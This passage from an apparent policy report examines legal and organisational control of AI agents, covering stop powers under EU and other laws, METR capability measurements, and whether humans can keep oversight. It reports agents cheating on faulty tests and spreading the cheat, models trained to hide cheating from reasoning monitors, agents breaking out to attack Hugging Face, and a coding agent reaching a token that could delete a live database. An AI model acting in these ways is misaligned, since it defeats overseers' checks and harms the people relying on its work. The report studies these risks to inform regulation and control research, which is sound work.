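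A single request can also change an agent's legal status. An HR manager at the retailer might ask a general office agent to choose the best 20 of 200 CVs. According to Perez, a company that changes a system's purpose in this way can take on the provider's duties. The retailer would become responsible for testing an agent it did not build and managing its risks. The original developer would normally have to supply information and reasonable technical access, unless it had clearly told customers not to turn the agent into a high-risk system. This change of purpose could therefore leave the retailer with duties it has no practical way to fulfil.

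The Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026. Nannini and colleagues advise developers to begin with a full inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. They also recommend using controls outside the model to limit the agent's access. The retailer's register and its restrictions in the payment system would be a good start on both.

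Two regulators may end up supervising the same agent. Under the omnibus, the AI Office supervises most systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model. If OpenAI sold the retailer a hiring agent based on its own model, the AI Office would generally supervise OpenAI, and an Irish authority would supervise the retailer. The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to systems, appoint outside experts and fine companies that refuse to cooperate. But when a national authority asks it to act, it has up to four months to say whether it will. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that governments have the expertise and money to supervise agents effectively.

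### Forty instruments and seven binding stops

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements for stopping in only seven. The share is low partly because of which documents the survey included. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, and eleven are voluntary. Without those, the figure is seven out of sixteen.

| Law | Who stops what | Main limitation |
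|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Deployers must suspend risky high-risk systems; overseers must be able to halt them | No public authority can operate the built-in stop |
| Korea's informatisation act | Heads of central government agencies can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body | Many agencies share the power, and none leads |
| Korea's AI framework act, 2026 | A minister can order a company to cease or correct a breach of its safety duties | The order follows an investigation |
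| Vietnam's AI law, 2026 | Developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident; state agencies can require suspension or recall | The duty generally begins only after an incident |
| China's generative AI measures, 2023 | Regulators can order a service suspended | The main concern is unlawful content |
| China's measures on human-like AI, 2026 | Providers must restrict or stop a service if they discover a major security threat; regulators can also order a stop | They cover services that imitate human interaction |
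| California's AI Transparency Act | A provider must revoke the licence of a customer that disables labels identifying AI-made content | The system keeps running for everyone else |

Korea's framework act also requires providers of "high-impact" AI to assign human oversight, but it does not explicitly require them to be able to stop the system. The older Korean law comes closer to providing an emergency power, although Perez doubts that it would work in an emergency without an institution to run it. Vietnam's law divides responsibilities more clearly than any other national law in the survey. It has been in force only since March 2026, so it is too early to know whether companies and officials will use it well.

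None of the forty fully settles who must coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again. Under the EU Act, the retailer must notify the supplier and the authority when it suspends its hiring agent, but nobody has to confirm that every part of the agent has stopped. Suppliers generally have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, ten if someone has died, and two in certain especially serious or widespread cases. Those deadlines are far too long for coordinating the shutdown of an agent that is still sending letters, though they may suit a regulator studying a faulty product.

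China's 2026 measures partly address preservation by requiring providers to keep records when they stop a service because of a major security threat. Providers must also plan for the end of a service and warn its users. The largest remaining gap concerns restarting a system. The EU Act does not settle what evidence Byrne would need before switching the hiring agent back on, or who should approve it. A company can write its own conditions for restarting, as the retailer did for refunds, but two companies sharing an agent may write incompatible ones.

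### The United States and Britain

Executive Order 14,409, from June 2026, directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the US government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release. According to Perez, the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing and does not establish who may halt a deployed model. Later that month, the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding", contains no provision for stopping a system.

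The federal government has set stricter rules for its own use of AI. In memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies to test high-impact systems before deployment, monitor them, train their operators and provide human oversight. Agencies also had to plan to discontinue systems that did not comply, although officials could grant waivers. These rules do not apply to private employers.

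State laws focus on disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, including some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Perez points out that neither law specifies what the recipient should do next or gives it power to interrupt the model. Still, officials can learn from a report about a danger they would otherwise miss, which matters after the long silence over OpenAI's agents in spring 2026.

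From January 2027, Colorado will let people who suffer an adverse outcome from a consequential automated decision request human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under that qualification, a rejected job applicant could have to dispute whether the employer can afford a review before anyone reconsiders the application.

Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact, which Britain would pursue during its 2027 presidency of the G20. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the Compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. That order might make rules more consistent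 across countries, but the Compact gives British companies no new duties, and any agreement would still need a way to deal with governments or firms that ignored it.

### Liability and procurement

A company may take more care if it expects to pay for the harm its system causes. Air Canada had to compensate a passenger for its chatbot's mistake, even though no law dealt specifically with chatbots. An applicant whom the Dublin software unlawfully disadvantaged could likewise bring a discrimination claim against the retailer. But someone who receives a two-line rejection has no reason to suspect that a career break lowered her ranking. The AI Act would help by requiring the retailer to tell applicants about the system and, in many cases, to explain its role in a decision if they ask.

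Nannini and colleagues include the EU's revised Product Liability Directive among the laws that apply to developers of agents. The directive treats software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that a defect caused them harm, but not that anyone was negligent. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers harms such as injury and property damage, but not the loss of a chance at a warehouse job, so Byrne's applicants would have to rely on discrimination law.

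Buyers can demand safeguards before any harm occurs. The retailer could refuse to buy hiring software unless the supplier provides usable logs, a working way to stop the software, and test results for applicants with career breaks. One shop may have little influence over a large supplier, but a government that buys for hundreds of offices has much more. A companion to the 2025 US memorandum told agencies to guard against dependence on a single AI supplier when buying systems. Avoiding such dependence also makes it easier to withdraw a system, because the agency can take its data elsewhere. Buying power can also weaken safeguards, as when the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's restrictions on the use of Claude.

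### The case for binding duties

An employer that pays people to read CVs carefully has higher costs than a rival whose software rejects applicants unread. Applicants bear most of the harm from a bad ranking but have no say in which method the employer uses. A binding duty of human review makes both employers pay for it. The duty also still applies after a change of management, whereas a company can rewrite a voluntary policy when it becomes inconvenient. Perez found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI promise in their safety policies to delay or halt development or withhold deployment in some circumstances, but do not commit to building a way to stop a model already in use.

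*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) reports industry warnings that compliance costs will drive AI development to less restrictive countries. For the retailer, the expense could be modest. Reading all 1,200 CVs for three minutes each would take 60 hours, which at €30 an hour would add €1,800, or €30 for each person hired. The supplier's costs are a more serious concern. If testing and documentation cost €200,000, a supplier with 2,000 customers could recover the money by charging each one €100, while a newcomer with 20 customers would have to charge €10,000. These figures are illustrative, but this kind of disadvantage is why the omnibus gives smaller companies a simpler way to meet some requirements. Those concessions should not weaken the safeguards, because a small supplier's software can reject as many people as a large one's.

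A company can also comply with a legal duty on paper without keeping control of its system. The retailer could appoint a trained overseer, keep every log and display a warning about automation bias, and Byrne could still approve each shortlist in a few seconds. Regulators could make such empty compliance harder by checking results as well as documents. They might plant ten plainly qualified applicants near the bottom of a test ranking, as the retailer plants faulty refund decisions, or watch the staff stop the software. These tests take more work than reading a policy, and a regulator with few technical staff could run only a few each year.

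The objection that the rules are premature has some merit. Detailed technical requirements can become outdated quickly, and Nannini and colleagues report that by early 2026 only one of the main draft standards under the Act had completed its public enquiry. A company that built its compliance around the other drafts might have had to redo the work. But Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues quote Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, who said that the proposed omnibus "will let loose unsafe AI systems in the EU". Her warning may be too sweeping, since existing law still covers many harms, but the delay leaves applicants without the Act's specific protections for another 16 months.

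The omnibus postponed the technical requirements that depend on unfinished European standards, along with duties that do not. Lawmakers could have delayed only the technical requirements, because an employer does not need a standard to appoint a competent person, tell applicants that software is ranking them, keep the logs it already has, or suspend a system that appears to discriminate.

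## How far organisational control can go as AI systems become more capable

The law can make an employer appoint a competent overseer, but competence may not be enough if AI systems become far more capable than their overseers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people can keep control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published with the Knight Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, they argue that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, which allows for very large effects.

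### The case for control

The argument begins with slow adoption, since organisations need years to rearrange their work around a better model, however suddenly it appears. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but its use took up at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. If organisations adopt AI slowly, they have time to find such faults.

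Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. A model that can devise a perfect fraud still needs access to an account to commit it. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing and want organisations to stop those capabilities from becoming power. They doubt that AI will be much more capable than people who use AI themselves, except in a few activities such as chess, where speed matters most.

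Some argue against having a person approve every action, because reviewers would start approving actions without checking them or the organisation would lose business to a less careful rival. They prefer audits, least privilege (giving a system only the access it needs), and monitoring that calls in a person when a system behaves unusually. They would add fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers like those that halt trading on stock exchanges.

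Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to want measures that keep AI under human control. They argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying, and that regulation can cover the cases where the market fails. A system would have to work reliably on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with more important ones. It might behave well only until it had enough power to misbehave, but they regard deception as an engineering problem, partly because developers can examine a model's internal workings. They leave military AI out of their analysis and present all this as the most likely outcome.

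Mathematics now looks like another exception to the premise about ability, because AI systems have proved results that people had sought for decades. This weakens the premise about power less, since proving a theorem doesn't give a system access to money or other resources. The premise that systems earn trust step by step describes what organisations should do more than what they usually do. For example, PocketOS never decided to trust a coding agent with its live database, but the agent found a token that could be used to delete it.

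### How the 2026 incidents changed the argument

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded in September to the attack on Hugging Face and similar events. They conceded that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while a developer is building and testing a model, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly agents could become good at hacking.

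They argue that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that controlling more capable agents remains an unsolved problem. They say control can keep pace only if companies and governments invest in research, usable tools and organisational change. This position is more demanding than their 2025 one because it depends on research that has not yet succeeded. They want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do, and they see standards for organisational governance as a key way to slow the leading developers. In May, they had set out the downsides of more drastic measures in an essay featured in the Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026).

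Kapoor and Narayanan also think that events support their expectation of gradual change. They point out that the agents' misbehaviour became public, and provoked a fierce reaction, while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. That describes the known incidents fairly, but people will discover the agents that hide badly before those that hide well, so the known incidents would look much the same if some agents were already better at hiding. Even without any concealment, Anthropic's search of its own test records at first missed one of four break-ins.

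### When work outruns checking

METR measures AI progress with a "time horizon". Its researchers time skilled people on each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then give the same tasks to an AI agent. They fit a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the agent's chance of success on this curve is 50 per cent.

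The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 27-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work alone, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people in the comparison also knew little about each task beforehand, so an experienced employee might be quicker than they were.

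Suppose the retailer gives coding agents tasks that would each take an engineer 24 hours. An agent finishes one in four hours, and an engineer needs three hours to review the result. One engineer can keep up with one agent. Ten agents produce 30 hours of reviewing every four hours, which would occupy seven or eight engineers continuously. If the agents succeed only half the time, the engineers also have to identify which results are wrong.

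The time horizon is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

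Ordinary work is also messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real one and 41 times as long as Google's. If real work improved as fast as the benchmark, a 41-fold gap would put it only about 19 months behind the benchmark, but Naam finds that the gap is growing. AI models also have weak judgement. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

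These findings are stronger evidence against forecasts of imminent automation than against the concern about checking AI's work. AI is advancing fastest on work that software can score, and software can also do part of the review of that work. The rest of the review needs human judgement, and a company cannot double its capacity for that every few months.

AI also speeds up the development of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range is roughly 1.3 to three times, and AI probably accounts for most of the increase. A developer might take six months to build a system and three to check it. If it built twice as fast but checked no faster, each system would take as long to check as to build, and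 its reviewers would have no time to spare. Outsiders cannot fully assess METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Human approval of every action becomes unworkable early on as AI systems get faster. Limits set in advance, such as the refund agent's daily cap, still work at high speed, and sample audits can still find patterns. Automated monitoring can keep up with agents, but its value depends on technical progress in recognising harmful behaviour. A rule that development must wait until checks are complete can work at any speed, provided the developer accepts the delay.

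### When systems respond to their overseers

Besides recognising tests, AI systems may learn to get round safeguards. Rosenbacke and colleagues report a warning from the UN's scientific panel that today's safeguards may not hold once systems can understand and plan around them.

Developers can accidentally train models to hide cheating from monitors. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites research by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor detected cheating by reading a model's written reasoning. Once the monitor's judgement became part of the training reward, agents under strong training pressure kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed it. Developers should therefore keep some monitors separate from training, so that training does not reward models for evading them.

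Vaid's research used 17 preregistered experiments, with 20,111 agents and six frontier models, to examine how cheating spreads. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. They could submit correct code that failed this test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to pass the test, which their instructions forbade. When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated.

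In the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with each submission marked as accepted or rejected. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent when it contained only honest work. A third of agents in teams also cheated in the first round, when the record was empty and they had no example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when given that sentence, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it.

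Catching cheats gave limited protection. In Vaid's tests, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Vaid also tested several other remedies.

| Remedy | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| An honest agent warns its teammates | 61 of 80 agents | 12 after one warning, 2 after two |
| The record says an audit reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
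| The record admits the test is faulty (three models) | 86%, 61% and 95% | 44%, 32% and 81% |
| Honest agents post warnings in networks of 256 agents | 30% | 12% |

Warnings worked much less well once the record included an accepted cheat. In that situation, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning. In the networks, each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated in 44 per cent of cases, compared with 2 per cent for those without one. However, when the networks moved to a new problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

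Cheating can spread this way without agents plotting against their overseers. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission to cheat. He also suggests that a cheat shows them a method that works, which would explain why many copied code that had been rejected. The experiments covered only programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. They show that cheating can spread quickly, but not how often this happens in companies.

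The choice of model also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Anthropic's coding agent on it 200 times. The agent never copied the cheat, but never removed it. Another study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so a company should test any model in its own setting.

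A company can act on these results without waiting for better models. It can move rejected code out of the shared record, keep a copy for its auditors, and repair the faulty test. It can also give new work to a fresh agent. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in 70 per cent of cases if they continued the same conversation. The rate was 39 per cent for fresh agents that received only the first agent's notes, and 32 per cent for agents that had seen no accepted cheat. Companies should also test agents in groups, because a model that behaves well alone may not do so in a team.

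Permissions and independent logs help against a system that tries to evade control, as long as it cannot break the software that enforces them. Detecting a model that conceals its intentions depends much more on technical progress.

### When competition makes control expensive

In their Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor treat races to cut safety as an old problem with a known remedy, regulation. American steamboat and meatpacking companies neglected safety while other people suffered the consequences, and the race ended when regulation made the companies bear them. They think safety helped Waymo commercially in the self-driving car industry, while Cruise fell behind after losing its licence. They concede that social media turned out differently, partly because its harms are much harder to trace to a particular product.

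Suppose checking an agent properly costs a company £200,000 a year and prevents £500,000 of harm, of which only £100,000 would fall on the company. The company saves a net £100,000 by dropping the checks, and a rival that keeps them has higher costs. If the law makes the company pay for all the harm, dropping the checks costs it £300,000 more than it saves. This remedy works only if courts can trace the harm to the company and the company has enough money to pay. It works poorly for a disaster whose damage exceeds the company's assets or crosses borders.

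The heads of the leading AI developers have described such a race among themselves. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the industry must slow down improvements to its most advanced models. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details still needed work. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that each company can slow itself but not the others. Investors add to the pressure. One estimate puts Anthropic's computing agreements in the eleven months to August 2026 at up to $517 billion.

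Amodei's proposals include tighter export controls on chips and a deal with China. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that the deal would require safety tests before release and set a speed limit on using AI to automate AI development. Amodei considers more ambitious global agreements unlikely. The statements deserve some caution, because a slowdown that bound everyone would benefit the companies already in front, and the claim that they cannot stop alone gives them a convenient reason to carry on. However, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack without waiting for its rivals.

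Kulveit and colleagues apply a similar concern to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need their taxes and labour, and companies need people as workers and customers. If AI does more of the work, institutions need people less, and people lose influence even if every AI system follows its instructions. Voting and consumer choice may also become less effective as people lose economic power.

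Every large retailer could hand its buying, hiring and refunds to AI agents, each with a named owner and a tested off switch. Any owner could then stop an agent, but a retailer that kept its agents off for long would lose its customers to the others. This argument that competition could weaken human control remains largely theoretical, and it is too pessimistic if people use their votes and laws in time to protect their position. Slow adoption would give them that time, but it could also make the change too gradual for anyone to object.

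Voluntary policies are the measure most likely to fail under competition, and the authority to stop a system weakens when exercising it would ruin the business. Duties that apply to every competitor hold up better. A company that keeps enough trained staff to work without its agents may lose business to rivals that avoid that expense, unless the law requires them to keep such staff too. An international speed limit would also need technical progress, so that each country could check that the others were complying.

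### Necessary and sufficient

Institutions can be necessary for control without being sufficient. The manufacturer with the parts-ordering agent needed someone with the authority to switch the agent off, and a better off switch would not have helped. But even alert and independent people cannot stop a system whose misbehaviour they cannot detect. Most of the evidence for organisational measures comes from systems that people could have stopped. METR judged the risk from Anthropic's July models to be low mainly because of the models' limited abilities. Perez found that among agentic systems that were not stopped, the technology to stop them was missing more often than the authority to do so, although most of these systems were vehicles or robots.

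Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply to their critics is that even a brilliant system needs access, and people decide whether to grant it. Critics can answer that software enforces those decisions, and a model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws may get past it. Agents attacked Hugging Face even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Narayanan and Kapoor can respond that defenders can use the same models to find and repair the flaws first. That is plausible, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept that more capable agents could upset the balance between attack and defence.

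Future events could weaken either side's case.

| Observation | Claim it would weaken |
|---|---|
| Hospitals, banks and utilities give new agents wide powers within months of release | Slow adoption will leave time to find faults |
| AI clearly beats trained teams at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests | People with AI tools will remain a match for AI |
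| An agent escapes from a test environment that its developer has secured with the best known methods | Known controls are enough if companies use them |
| Skilled outsiders repeatedly fail to defeat a developer's monitoring over several generations of models | Control must fall behind capability |
| Customers and investors consistently move to developers that delay releases for safety | Competition will force companies to give up control |

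Narayanan and Kapoor themselves made the predictions about forecasting and persuasion. They would not count getting people to give a small bonus to charity as a test of the persuasion prediction, because people often do that willingly. Their critics should be equally specific about how long control would have to hold to change their minds. So far, METR's exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI support the critics, because outsiders found new weaknesses in the monitoring both times.

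If a developer detects no misbehaviour, its AI systems may be behaving well or may be hiding their misbehaviour successfully. The developer can learn more by secretly instructing a model to misbehave in a secure test and counting how often monitors and staff notice. But a model that follows instructions to misbehave may be easier to catch than one that misbehaves without them.
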